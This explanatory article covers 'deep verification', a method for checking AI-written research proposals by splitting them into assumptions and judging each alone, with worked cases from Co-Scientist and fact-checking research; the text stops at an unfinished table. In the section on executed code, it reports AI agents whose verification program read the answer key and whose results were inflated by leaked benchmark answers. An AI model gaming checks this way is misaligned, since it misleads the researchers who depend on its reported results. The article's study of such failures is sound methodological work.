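# Checking an AI-written proposal assumption by assumption: how the method finds hidden errors and how to tell when an error is fatal

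## What deep verification is and where it comes from

Deep verification is a method of looking for errors in a research proposal, usually one that an AI system has written. The checker splits the proposal into the assumptions it depends on, judges each one separately, and then works out whether any false ones invalidate the main claim. Researchers at Google introduced it under that name in February 2025 as part of Co-Scientist, an AI system that writes research proposals for scientists, and their version remains the best documented.

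The method exists because a long proposal can read well and still have one wrong part. Suppose a proposal rests on twenty assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are true is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the proposal probably contains at least one false assumption. How much that matters depends on which assumption is false. A wrong incubation time takes an afternoon to correct, but a wrong statement about what a protein does may leave nothing worth testing.

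The wrong part of a proposal is harder to spot when a machine wrote it. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. It produces false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so readers can infer very little from polish, which in a human author is at least some sign of care. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop, with a task to finish and often with tools such as web search. These agents now produce research hypotheses, which are proposed answers to a scientific question that are definite enough for an experiment to count against them.

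*When AI Does Science* (2025) audits Kosmos, an AI system that generates and investigates hypotheses largely by itself, on three hypotheses in radiation biology. The auditors found that Kosmos could produce biologically sensible ideas, but they counted two of the three hypotheses as failures. Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a hypothesis can make sense to a biologist and still be wrong.

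A year later, *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) argued that verification had replaced generation as the limiting factor in AI-assisted science, because researchers can tell a supported answer from a misread or invented one only by redoing the work. Skipping that work is also becoming riskier as proposals go to lab equipment, where a false assumption can waste experimental resources as well as a reader's time. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows solid materials from reacting gases, and had it design a safe chemical route to MXenes, a family of materials a few atoms thick.

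### Terms, with an invented proposal

Most of the vocabulary is easier to learn from an example, such as a hypothetical proposal that an existing blood-pressure drug will slow liver scarring. The argument is that the drug blocks a receptor (R), that scar-forming liver cells carry R, and that blocking R makes these cells produce less collagen, the fibrous protein in scars. The plan is to give the drug to mice for two weeks and measure the collagen in their livers.

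The core claim is the statement the proposal is meant to support, which in this example is that the drug slows liver scarring. The details and the experimental plan are separate from it. An assumption is any statement, stated or not, that must be true for some part of the proposal to hold. "The scar-forming cells carry R" is an assumption of the argument, and "two weeks is long enough for a difference to show" is an assumption of the plan. A sub-assumption is a smaller statement that an assumption depends on.

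A hidden premise is an assumption that an argument uses without stating. For example, the argument about the drug works only if a dose that patients can tolerate is enough to block R in the liver, but the imaginary author never wrote that down. A link is the inference from some assumptions to the next statement, and it can be bad even when every statement around it is true. The step from "the cells make less collagen" to "scarring slows" is a link.

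The alternative to deep verification is holistic judging, in which a model reads the whole text and gives a single verdict. This is quick and takes little compute, and most of Co-Scientist's own reviewing works roughly this way.

### Co-Scientist and its six reviews

Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) announced Co-Scientist on 19 February 2025 in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* and opened it to selected research organisations. Nature published the peer-reviewed account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng, Daryin and colleagues, 2026), on 19 May 2026, alongside a paper on Robin, a comparable system from FutureHouse (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Co-Scientist and Robin are both multi-agent systems, in which several specialised agents divide the research work.

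A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. A Supervisor agent turns the goal into a plan and assigns tasks. The Generation agent reads the literature and writes hypotheses, and the Proximity agent groups similar ones so that the system does not keep exploring the same idea. The Reflection agent reviews the hypotheses. The Ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares them in pairs through simulated debates, and the Evolution agent refines and combines the leading ones. A Meta-review agent collects findings from the reviews and debates, feeds them back to the other agents, and writes the final overview for the scientist.

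The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. A hypothesis gains points by beating another, and gains more for beating a highly rated one. The rating measures which hypotheses win arguments judged by a language model. Gottweis and Natarajan found that higher ratings went with more correct answers on a set of hard science questions, but they also note that the rating is the system's evaluation of itself and isn't based on independent ground truth. A persuasive hypothesis with a false premise could therefore do well. The Reflection agent is responsible for catching the false premise, and the Nature paper describes six kinds of review that it performs.

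The initial review is a quick screen, done without outside tools, that removes hypotheses that are plainly flawed, unsafe or already known. In the full review, the agent searches the web for relevant articles and uses them to assess the correctness, quality and novelty of the remaining hypotheses. Deep verification is a further review that looks for subtle errors in complicated hypotheses. In the observation review, the agent checks whether the hypothesis would explain existing experimental findings, especially odd ones, better than current theories do. In the simulation review, the model steps through the proposed mechanism or experiment in its own reasoning and notes where it might fail. The tournament review adjusts the full reviews to account for weaknesses that recur as the competition goes on.

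The full review also covers a hypothesis's assumptions, and a simulation may reveal a false one. But in both cases the model evaluates the hypothesis as a whole, and a coherent story can make its weakest part seem more credible. Deep verification is the only one of the six that breaks the hypothesis into parts and judges each part separately.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the system uses most of its computation to verify hypotheses, by cross-checking claims against the literature and databases such as ChEMBL (on drug-like molecules) and UniProt (on proteins). That majority covers verification in general, and the paper gives no separate share for deep verification.

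### The published procedure

The Methods section of the Nature paper lists the stages in order. The liver example shows what each stage does, but the paper's own example of splitting a proposal into assumptions is about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

The agent first splits the hypothesis into its assumptions. For the liver proposal, these would include that the drug acts on R, that R is present on the scar-forming cells, that blocking R has the proposed effect, and that a two-week trial is adequate.

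It then splits each assumption again. "The scar-forming cells carry R" becomes three smaller statements: that human livers contain R, that R sits on these cells and not just on their neighbours, and that the cells still carry it once scarring is under way. Each of these is easier to check against published experiments. The original assumption could easily be accepted because a paper found R somewhere in the liver.

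Next the agent decontextualises the sub-assumptions by rewriting each one so that a reader can understand and judge it without the original text. For example, "They still carry it at this stage" becomes "Human hepatic stellate cells carry receptor R on their surface during advanced liver scarring", which someone could look up. The rewriting also keeps the rest of the proposal out of the judge's sight, so the proposal's argument can't sway the judge.

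The agent then checks whether each statement is correct, independently of the others. It looks for anything that would invalidate the hypothesis and summarises why a wrong assumption might do so. For the liver proposal, the agent might report that the scar-forming cells lose R as the disease advances and that collagen in mice takes longer than two weeks to change.

After finding the wrong assumptions, the agent asks whether each one is fundamental to the hypothesis, because a list of errors alone isn't enough to decide what to do about them. An assumption is fundamental when the core claim loses all its support without it. If the cells have no R in advanced disease, the proposal's whole argument for treating advanced scarring fails. The drug might still help by some other route, but the proposal gives no reason to think so. The two-week trial isn't a fundamental error, because a longer trial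 would fix it without changing the core claim.

The agent records this assessment in its review. Hypotheses with invalidating errors may then be filtered out, while the system corrects errors that are not fundamental when it refines the hypothesis. If each proposal has twenty assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be correct, rejecting every proposal with an error would discard nearly two thirds of them, many for errors that could be fixed in a sentence.

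### What an outsider can rebuild

The Nature paper describes deep verification in its Methods text, and a reader would expect to find the working detail in two of its supplements. Supplementary Note 8 contains pseudocode, an outline of the program's logic halfway between English and code. Note 9.2 lists prompts, the written instructions given to the agents. The Methods text and the pseudocode describe slightly different procedures.

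| Stage | Methods text | Pseudocode (Note 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Split into assumptions | Yes | Yes, core assumptions only |
| Split again into sub-assumptions | Yes | No |
| Decontextualise | Yes | No |
| Judge each one | For correctness, independently | For plausibility |
| Summarise reasons for invalidation | Yes | No |
| Ask whether a wrong assumption is fundamental | Yes | No |
| What happens next | Filtering, or refinement of lesser errors | The hypothesis goes to the tournament |

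The pseudocode in Note 8 is a simplification, and the running system may well do everything in the middle column, but a programmer who worked from the note alone would build a noticeably weaker checker. It would test whether assumptions are plausible rather than correct, so it could miss many errors, because the false assumptions that survive in a fluent proposal are mostly plausible. Without the second split, it could also miss a false detail inside a broad claim that is roughly right. And without the question about fundamental assumptions, it would have no step for deciding how a failed check affects the core claim.

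The prompts would answer most of these questions, but Note 9.2 contains none for deep verification. Prompts are a large part of the method in a system of this kind. They would show how finely the agent should split a proposal, whether it should look for hidden premises or only stated ones, whether the judge answers yes or no or gives a degree of confidence, and what test makes an assumption fundamental. An outsider can rebuild the sequence of stages from the paper and try it with any capable model, but can't reproduce Google's particular checker. Two teams could follow the Methods text faithfully and get different verdicts on the same proposal, with no published reference to show which was closer to the original.

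Access to the product may not reveal which version of deep verification it runs. Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that individual researchers would get Co-Scientist through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, and its outline of the system describes the Reflection agent as a "virtual peer reviewer". Google Cloud's undated product page, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, also describes the agent as checking hypotheses for correctness, quality and safety. The page does not mention deep verification, so a customer cannot learn from it whether the agent on sale runs the full procedure, the shorter one in the pseudocode, or something newer.

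### Ancestors and neighbours

The ideas behind deep verification are older than Co-Scientist. FActScore (2023) split model-written text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make a single claim, and counted how many a trusted source supported. Chain-of-Verification, from the same year, had a model write questions to check its own draft and answer them separately, so that mistakes in the draft would not affect the answers.

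*AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in scientific research, describes two earlier fact-checking methods that take a similar approach, HiSS and ProToCo. Both use multiple prompts to validate each part of a claim, and the survey reports that they improve reliability.

Research proposals differ from the texts that most of these methods were made for. A biography or a news claim mostly reports things that somebody has already written down, so a checker can compare each piece with a source. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can tell good research ideas from bad ones, applies this approach to proposals. It used GPT-5.4 to split each pairing of a hypothesis with an experimental plan into minimal factual claims, retrieve supporting passages, and verify every claim against the scientific paper the proposal came from. *SoundnessBench* includes the splitting prompt, so other researchers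 can repeat that step. But the check measures faithfulness, which is whether the extracted proposal matches its source paper. A proposal could pass and still rest on a false premise that the original scientists shared. Deep verification has to establish whether the premise is true, and for a new idea there may be no document that contains the answer.

In a more recent design, a human researcher judges whether the assumptions are true, a task Co-Scientist gives to a language model. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, the AI proposes assumptions that were missing from the researcher's input, and the researcher approves or rejects each one. The AI then reasons from the approved list in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. If the AI needs further assumptions along the way, it can add them, and the researcher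 reviews those together with the results. Lean can certify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of cells or receptors.

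## Splitting a proposal into assumptions that can be checked alone

The split limits what the rest of deep verification can find. If an assumption is missing from the list, nobody checks it, and if it is listed in a weaker form, the judge checks only that form. Both mistakes are hard to spot afterwards because the finished review still looks thorough.

The input is the whole proposal, meaning the hypothesis, the reasoning behind it and the experimental plan. In the ALS example in the supplement to Gottweis and colleagues' Nature paper, the Reflection agent also had other reviews of the same hypothesis. The output is a list of statements that are each true or false on their own. It is safer for the checker to draw this list from the finished text than to reuse one from Co-Scientist's Generation agent, which builds some hypotheses by chaining together testable assumptions and sub-assumptions.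 Reusing that agent's list would preserve its gaps.

### Kinds of assumption

In the liver proposal, "the scar-forming cells carry R" is a stated fact, which somebody may already have measured. "Blocking R makes these cells produce less collagen" is a causal step, which needs stronger evidence. A study that found R on collagen-rich cells would be consistent with this step, but equally consistent with scarring causing the cells to make R. To test the step, someone has to block R and see whether the cells produce less collagen. When the splitter writes a causal step as its own statement, a judge can look it up.

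Assumptions about quantity are easy to miss because proposals often say that something happens without saying how much. For example, "the drug blocks R" might be true only at fifty times the dose a patient can take. The hypothesis in the ALS case never mentions an amount, but the Reflection agent produced the assumption that the stress on the cell is strong enough to significantly affect where a certain protein sits.

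Feasibility assumptions concern whether the plan can work in practice. Another Co-Scientist proposal was to treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a blood cancer, with KIRA6, which inhibits a stress sensor called IRE1α. In its full review, the agent listed seven assumptions, including that 100 nanomolar to 10 micromolar was a sensible range of concentrations to test and that KIRA6 would be tolerably safe. It rated the range plausible and the safety unknown. The list doesn't show that a wrong range would mean repeating an assay, whereas a wrong guess about safety could end the project.

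Hidden premises are the hardest to list because the splitter has to work out what the text leaves unsaid. One variant of deep verification, in which the agent asks probing questions, suits them well. Co-Scientist had proposed treating AML with reparixin, a drug that blocks the receptors CXCR1 and CXCR2. The agent asked why blocking those receptors alone should be enough, when AML often becomes resistant to drugs that hit a single target. The assumption that a treatment will be enough by itself is a typical hidden premise. The agent then answered by citing the proposal's planned follow-up studies, and conceded that they didn't guarantee success. The question was good, but the answer wasn't an independent check because it came largely from the proposal.

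### What a good split needs

Automated fact-checkers split long texts routinely, and their developers have written down what they want from a split. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, and Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, give overlapping requirements that come to five:

- Coverage: the pieces together contain everything in the original that someone could check.
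- No duplicates: no two pieces make the same statement.
- Faithfulness: each piece follows from the original, with nothing added.
- Right size: each piece is small enough for a single verdict.
- Understandable alone: a reader can judge each piece without the original text.

The faithfulness rule needs changing for research proposals. A fact-checker should add nothing to a news story, but someone checking a proposal has to add its hidden premises. The splitter should be allowed to add a statement only if the argument needs it.

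The requirements also conflict. Tran and colleagues give the example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." The obvious split is "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline". Nobody can check the second piece against a server log without knowing the time, but adding the time to it repeats information from the first piece.

The split also loses the word "because". Both pieces could be true even if the website went down for an unrelated reason, such as an expired certificate. The CREDENCE size rule encourages this loss, because it treats a subordinate clause such as "because the database crashed" as a sign that a piece is still too big. That may be tolerable in a news story, but in a research proposal the causal claim is often the part that most needs checking.

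Magomere and colleagues try to prevent splitting from losing the relationships in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and negation. Their model has to name these relationships before it splits the sentence, and then keep them in the pieces. It works on one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, so it may still miss relationships that span more text, such as the causal chain in a proposal, which can easily run longer than a page.

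Covering everything in a sentence conflicts with avoiding duplicate pieces. Three members of Magomere's team rated splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced each split. The FActScore prompt did as well on completeness as the team's own method but scored close to zero on uniqueness. It covered everything by producing many overlapping pieces, including trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

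Rewriting a piece so that it can be understood alone can change its meaning. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) discusses an AI-written answer about Canada. In "It does not have a king", the splitter only has to replace "it" with "Canada". "Queen Elizabeth II is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms" is harder, because dropping "also" and "other" leaves her with 15 realms in total, which is one too few. The correct rewrite says either 16 realms including Canada or 15 besides Canada. A piece may also need a date, because "Canada does not have a king" stopped being true in September 2022.

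How finely to split a text is partly a matter of taste. The same answer contains the sentence "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king", which Wang and colleagues say a checker could treat as one claim or two. When Elizabeth II was queen, both claims were true, but the second didn't follow from the first, since many constitutional monarchies have kings. A checker who treated the sentence as two separate claims would have missed that error.

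### How large a piece should be

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a piece by its atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it. A piece with one fact has atomicity 0, two facts give 1, and four facts give 2. Fragments that are partly trivial, such as "String exists" (from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*), have atomicity −1.

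Researchers found that different checkers work best with pieces of different sizes. A checker built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with access to retrieved evidence, was most confident about single facts. A smaller model trained specifically for fact-checking was most confident about pieces containing four facts, so no fixed splitting prompt could suit both.

Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small program to choose the size of the pieces, a method they call dynamic decomposition. The program decides whether to have a language model split each piece in two. During training, it receives a reward when a split increases the checker's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities the checker assigns to "true" and "false".

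On claims with two or four facts, confidence rose by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12, but only for claims from PerplexityAI, a search service that cites its sources. For ChatGPT's claims, which were more complex and less tied to sources, accuracy improved little or not at all as confidence rose. In one test on four-fact ChatGPT claims, confidence rose from 0.616 with the FActScore prompt to 0.644, while accuracy fell from 0.844 to 0.652. Research proposals are more like the ChatGPT claims, because often no source can settle their important statements. Choosing the size of each assumption by the checker's confidence would therefore be risky.

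Magomere and colleagues reward their splitter for three things: correct formatting, pieces that lead the checker to the right verdict, and pieces that another model judges to meet a quality checklist. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with only the first two rewards, it made fewer, coarser pieces. It also did worse than the same model without this training on a set of general-knowledge answers unlike its training data.

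The full method produced a moderate number of pieces and had the best overall accuracy of those compared. Accuracy here is measured by macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

| Method | Average pieces per text | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.51 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.76 |
| Distill and Align | 8.14 | 71.75 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.66 | 65.91 |

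A checker can miss one false detail among several true ones in a large piece. On a set of long chatbot answers, the checker that used dynamic decomposition recognised 94 per cent of the supported answers but only 8 per cent of the unsupported ones. Very small pieces add trivial statements and more chances for false alarms. But VeriScore made only slightly more pieces than Distill and Align, 8.33 against 8.14, and scored two points lower, so the score doesn't depend only on the number of pieces.

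All these tests used biographies and chatbot answers, so the best number for a research proposal could be quite different. A practical rule is to keep splitting a statement while a single experiment could show one part to be false without refuting another. One statement in the KIRA6 review needed a further split. The agent rated it plausible that blocking IRE1α would seriously disrupt protein handling in "AML cells", but in the laboratory the effect of KIRA6 varied greatly between AML cell lines. It was strongest in KG-1a, a line that resembles stem cells, while Gottweis and colleagues describe MOLM-13, the line the proposal targeted, as independent of IRE1α. They measured cell survival, which doesn't directly test protein handling, but a single verdict on "AML cells" was clearly too broad.

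### Scoring a split

Tran and colleagues score splits mainly with Semantic-F1, which compares a model's pieces with a reference split. A program converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest match in the other split, and averages the similarities in both directions. They also count near-duplicates and pieces that contain more than one assertion, and measure the share of names, dates and amounts from the original that still appear in the pieces.

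Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.993 out of 1 when splitting compound sentences written in the style of social media, and it kept every name and number. In denser news text, it kept only 84.4 per cent of the names and numbers. This rose to 99.8 per cent when the researchers listed what was missing and asked the model to try again. But about 4 per cent of repairs on the social-media sentences made the split worse, leaving a larger share of compound pieces than before.

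The score of 0.993 is weaker evidence of a good split than it seems. In the social-media set, 72 per cent of the sentences contain "because", and the reference splits cut sentences at conjunctions of this kind, so a model could drop every causal link and still score close to 1. When people compared two splits of the same text, Semantic-F1 matched the majority's preference in 45 cases out of 82, not much better than chance. It also requires a reference split, which a new research proposal won't have. Counting the names that survive the split requires only the original text, so it is more useful for proposals, although the program would have to recognise proteins and drugs as well as people and places.

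### The ALS example

The hypothesis is about the nuclear pore complex, a ring of proteins that lets molecules in and out of the cell nucleus. Nup98 and Nup62 are two of the proteins that control this movement. Cells can change how a protein behaves by attaching chemical groups to it after making it, which biologists call post-translational modification. The hypothesis concerns phosphorylation, which adds a phosphate group, and O-GlcNAcylation, which adds a sugar. TDP-43 is a protein that binds RNA, and in most ALS cases it forms clumps outside the nucleus of the affected nerve cells.

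Co-Scientist proposed that stress, such as a build-up of misfolded proteins, makes a cell modify two nuclear pore proteins, Nup98 and Nup62. In this hypothesis, the modified proteins interact differently with TDP-43, which gets stuck at the pore and disrupts transport between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. The proposed test is to grow motor neurons from the stem cells of ALS patients and healthy people, stress the neurons with chemicals or heat, and look for the modifications on Nup98 and Nup62.

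The supplement includes both the full review and the deep verification of this hypothesis, so a reader can compare the assumptions the Reflection agent found in each.

| Assumption | Full review | Deep verification, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Stress causes modifications of Nup98 and Nup62 | Yes | In a general form, without the two proteins |
| The modifications change how these proteins interact with TDP-43 | Yes | No |
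| The changed interaction keeps TDP-43 at the pore | Yes | Yes |
| Trapped TDP-43 disrupts transport | Yes | No |
| Disrupted transport contributes to ALS | Yes | Yes |
| Motor neurons are especially vulnerable | Yes | Yes |
| Nup98 and Nup62 interact with TDP-43 at the pore | Not separately | Yes |
| TDP-43 is present at the pore | Not separately | Yes |
| The stress is strong enough to affect where TDP-43 goes | No | Yes |

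The first row contains the clearest error. The hypothesis requires stress to modify Nup98 and Nup62. The deep verification restated this as "Cellular stress induces PTMs like phosphorylation and O-GlcNAcylation", where PTMs are post-translational modifications. The agent found strong support for that statement, but it cited proteins that are not part of the nuclear pore. It cited PERK and IRE1, two stress sensors that add phosphate to themselves when proteins misfold, and eIF2α, which PERK modifies in turn.

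The verdict is correct for the statement the agent checked, but it doesn't establish the statement the hypothesis needs. In the full review, the agent had kept the protein names and called the assumption plausible, but wrote that whether stress targets Nup98 and Nup62 specifically "needs experimental verification". The review designed to catch subtle errors was therefore more lenient on this point than the full review.

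The statement did not say which proteins were involved, and the agent came across this problem during the check. It reported that some studies found more O-GlcNAcylation under stress and others found less, and that the result probably depended on the kind of stress, the cell type and the proteins involved.

Decontextualising should make a statement more specific. A better version would have been "Cellular stress causes phosphorylation or O-GlcNAcylation of Nup98 and Nup62 in human motor neurons". One way to catch a weakened statement is to put it back into the argument and check whether the next step still follows. If stress modifies some unspecified proteins, nothing follows about TDP-43 at the nuclear pore. Tran and colleagues' count of surviving names would miss this weakening, even if it included protein names, because a name counts as preserved if it appears anywhere in the list, and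 both proteins appear in later items.

Other items have the opposite fault and still depend on the original text. A judge who can't see the proposal can't assess "Motor neurons are inherently more vulnerable to this mechanism" without knowing which mechanism is meant. The agent may have rewritten this item before judging it, but the one check in the supplement uses the same wording as the list.

Another assumption became weaker when it was split further. The list first states that Nup98 and Nup62 interact with TDP-43 at the pore, then splits this into two smaller assumptions, that Nup98 "can interact" with TDP-43 and that Nup62 can. The smaller assumptions leave out the pore, so an experiment that mixed the purified proteins in a test tube could confirm both without showing that the proteins meet in a living cell.

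The agent may well have included the two missing causal steps, because Gottweis and colleagues describe the output as abbreviated and the published list ends in an ellipsis. If the agent did overlook them, the gap is more serious. Every statement in the list could be true, and the proposed mechanism would still fail if the modifications made no difference to how the pore proteins hold TDP-43. An omitted item might also have named the two proteins in connection with stress. But shortening alone is unlikely to explain the weak first assumption, because the agent's evidence and verdict address the general version too.

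### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Proposals leave out some premises because everyone in the field already knows them. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* lists significance thresholds, units, definitions and sampling assumptions among the rules researchers commonly follow without documenting. It gives the example of a gym, where 40 plus 40 can make 100 because people count the bar as well as the plates.

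A splitter that works from the text is unlikely to find such a rule, and decontextualising may make the problem worse. Two liver laboratories might both write "advanced scarring" and mean different stages of disease. A judge who sees only the isolated statement will probably assume the more common meaning, and may then accept a paper about patients at the wrong stage.

The paper proposes that a researcher approve each assumption before and after the AI builds a formal proof in Lean. In one test, someone draws ten black balls from a box of 50. Across similar boxes, an average of 75 per cent of the balls are black, and the task is to find the chance that the next ball drawn is black. A short written solution can be convincing without mentioning that the drawn balls stay out of the box or which statistical distribution describes the mix of colours across boxes. The formal proof has to state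 both, so the researcher sees them.

The other three problems were to estimate the number of fish in a lake, to decide when to salt heating water so that it boils soonest, and to predict how fast coffee cools. Two AI agents, one using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol, worked on all four problems separately and got every answer right. The researcher reviewed each solution between one and six times and sent back anything unacceptable with comments. The assumptions and conclusions that needed human review took up 16 to 97 lines, in proofs of 115 to 428 lines.

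This largely solves the problem of unstated premises in a derivation. A formal version of the ALS argument would need the two steps missing from the published list to get from modified pore proteins to failed transport. It helps less with conventions, which can enter when someone translates a question into formal language. Lean would accept a proof that 40 plus 40 is 80, because the arithmetic is right. Only a person who knew about the bar and thought of it while reading the code would object.

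The tests also don't show how often a researcher would approve a false assumption. All four problems were much simpler than a new hypothesis about a disease. A physicist can approve a law of cooling because other people have tested it. If the ALS proposal went through the same process, the researcher would have to decide whether to approve "stress modifies Nup98 and Nup62", which is one of the claims the experiment is meant to test. Approval would then mean only that the assumption is reasonable enough to test.

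## Judging each assumption on its own

Once the list of statements is complete, the judge evaluates each one separately, without seeing the proposal. Whether this produces better verdicts depends on what information the judge loses and what other evidence it can consult.

### Why isolation can help

Hiding the proposal keeps its argument from swaying the judge. Someone who has just read why blocking R should slow liver scarring will readily accept that the scar-forming cells carry R, because the argument depends on it. A judge who sees only the claim about the cells has to look for evidence.

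Judging each assumption on its own also keeps true statements from hiding a false one. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with two claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims labelled as supported or refuted. According to both, APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, makes lab-grown neurons produce more amyloid-beta and attach more phosphate to a protein called tau. The claims differ on whether this delays or causes the degeneration of GABA neurons, which quieten other neurons.

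A checker that read each claim whole accepted both the "delays" version and the "causes" version, so it was wrong at least once. The evidence for the wording they shared outweighed the one word that differed. After Tran and colleagues split each claim into three statements, the checker accepted the statement with "delays" and rejected the one with "causes". This shows that splitting made the checker sensitive to the direction of the effect, but not that it got the direction right. The way the verdicts are combined also matters, since a simple majority of the three statements would still accept the "causes" claim.

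### What the judge loses

As in the ALS example, splitting the APOE4 claims dropped a detail that limited their scope. The original claims were about neurons grown from stem cells, but none of the three statements includes this detail, so a study of mice could now count as evidence.

A careful splitter can write scope and conditions back into a statement. Explaining why the statement matters is harder, because that usually brings back the author's argument, yet a judge often needs the explanation to decide how strict to be. For example, the leukaemia proposal assumed that KIRA6 would be tolerably safe, and doctors accept side effects in a drug for a deadly blood cancer that they would not accept in a blood-pressure tablet.

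A reasonable compromise is to write the required standard into the statement, but not tell the judge why the author believes it. For example, "The drug blocks R" could become "At a dose that patients can take for a year, the drug blocks at least 80 per cent of R in the liver".

Judging assumptions separately also misses problems that arise only when they are combined, and better wording can't fix this. "The mice in the trial have early scarring" and "The cells carry R only in late scarring" might both be true, and a judge who sees one statement at a time will accept both, but together they would make the trial pointless.

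### From memory to executed code

The easiest check is to ask a model what it remembers. This works for textbook facts, but it's weak protection against errors in an AI-written proposal. If the author and the judge are the same model, or two models with similar training, the judge may have learned the same mistake as the author. Hiding the proposal from the judge doesn't fix this. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that uses a reviewer from a different model family, which also reruns the study from its records. Using a different family makes shared mistakes less likely, although most models learn from much of the same text.

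Retrieved literature is better because it comes from outside the model and a reader can look it up, but the judge can still misread it. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) describes a model checking the claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure, and another put the total at 3,718 million US dollars. The model ignored the currencies and reported a conflict, although the two amounts are equivalent. In a sample of 100 claims, about 34 per cent showed this kind of failure, in which the model leaves a correct line of reasoning because it misreads evidence or fixes on something unimportant. Biology papers offer many chances for the same mistake because they report doses per kilogram, per litre and per cell.

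The literature may also be wrong. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of a newsletter on AI in science, summarises a World Bank team's account of an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The audit found substantive coding errors in 26 articles, although 85 per cent of the 110 were computationally reproducible, meaning that rerunning the code gives the published numbers. Even if every irreproducible article was among the 26, at least nine reproducible ones had errors.

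A calculation can settle some assumptions without relying on opinion. Suppose the liver drug reaches a concentration of 50 nanomolar at the highest dose patients can tolerate, and that blocking half the receptors takes 2,500 nanomolar. In the simplest model of binding, the share of receptors blocked is 50 / (50 + 2,500), or about 2 per cent. The proposal would need a very good explanation of how so little blocking could slow scarring. The result depends on the accuracy of the two measurements, which a reader can check.

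When an assumption concerns data or software, the checker can test it by running code. *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares this with reading alone. In this preprint, 936 AI agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies were experiments on language models, so other agents could check the results by computer. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) concentrates on originality, while Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) gives more detail about the checking.

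One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of each submission. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts (69 per cent), but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63 per cent), which disclosed the weakness. They could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one, so an objection was very weak evidence that a draft was broken.

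A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees found many useful criticisms by reading, but their ratings did not reliably predict which ones would overturn the conclusion.

Reading the code also exposed problems that the text did not show. When the referees were offline, the journal's AI editor read the code of three submissions and found that none matched its written claims. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another agent then examined its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

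The value of running code as a check depends on what the code does. Maier reports that the agents' audits recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. But *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) points out that a script can recreate a table from saved numbers without rerunning the experiment that produced them. The inflated 91.7 per cent would probably have passed such an audit, because the saved files contained the same inflated number.

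A check can also pass when it is applied to the wrong thing. In one experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI models examined the wrong program in 384 readings. Every automated safeguard passed because each tested whether the code was identical across conditions, and the same wrong program appeared in every condition. The AI agent running the study noticed only when it saw in a results sheet that a program had returned exactly the output its tests were supposed to reject.

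Someone also has to translate the assumption into code, and the translation may be wrong. The tool in *From Prose to Properties* (2026) turns research claims into executable tests, and it helped find two errors that the original researchers confirmed. Another failed test was evidence only against the tool's version of a claim, not the claim itself. The tool's developers also warn that passing a test does not certify a claim.

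### Testing against data: the Kosmos audit

The strongest check is an experiment designed to test the assumption, with data that nobody used to form it. The next best is a new analysis of existing data. *When AI Does Science* did this by comparing each of Kosmos's three radiation-biology hypotheses with a null model, which shows the results to expect if the genes Kosmos chose were nothing special. It replaced those genes with random ones thousands of times and counted how often the random genes did at least as well.

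The first hypothesis was that cells whose DNA-repair genes were more active before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that coordinates the reaction to DNA damage. The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly groups of other genes respond to radiation in breast cancer cells. The third was that the activity of 12 genes would predict how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

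| Prediction | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
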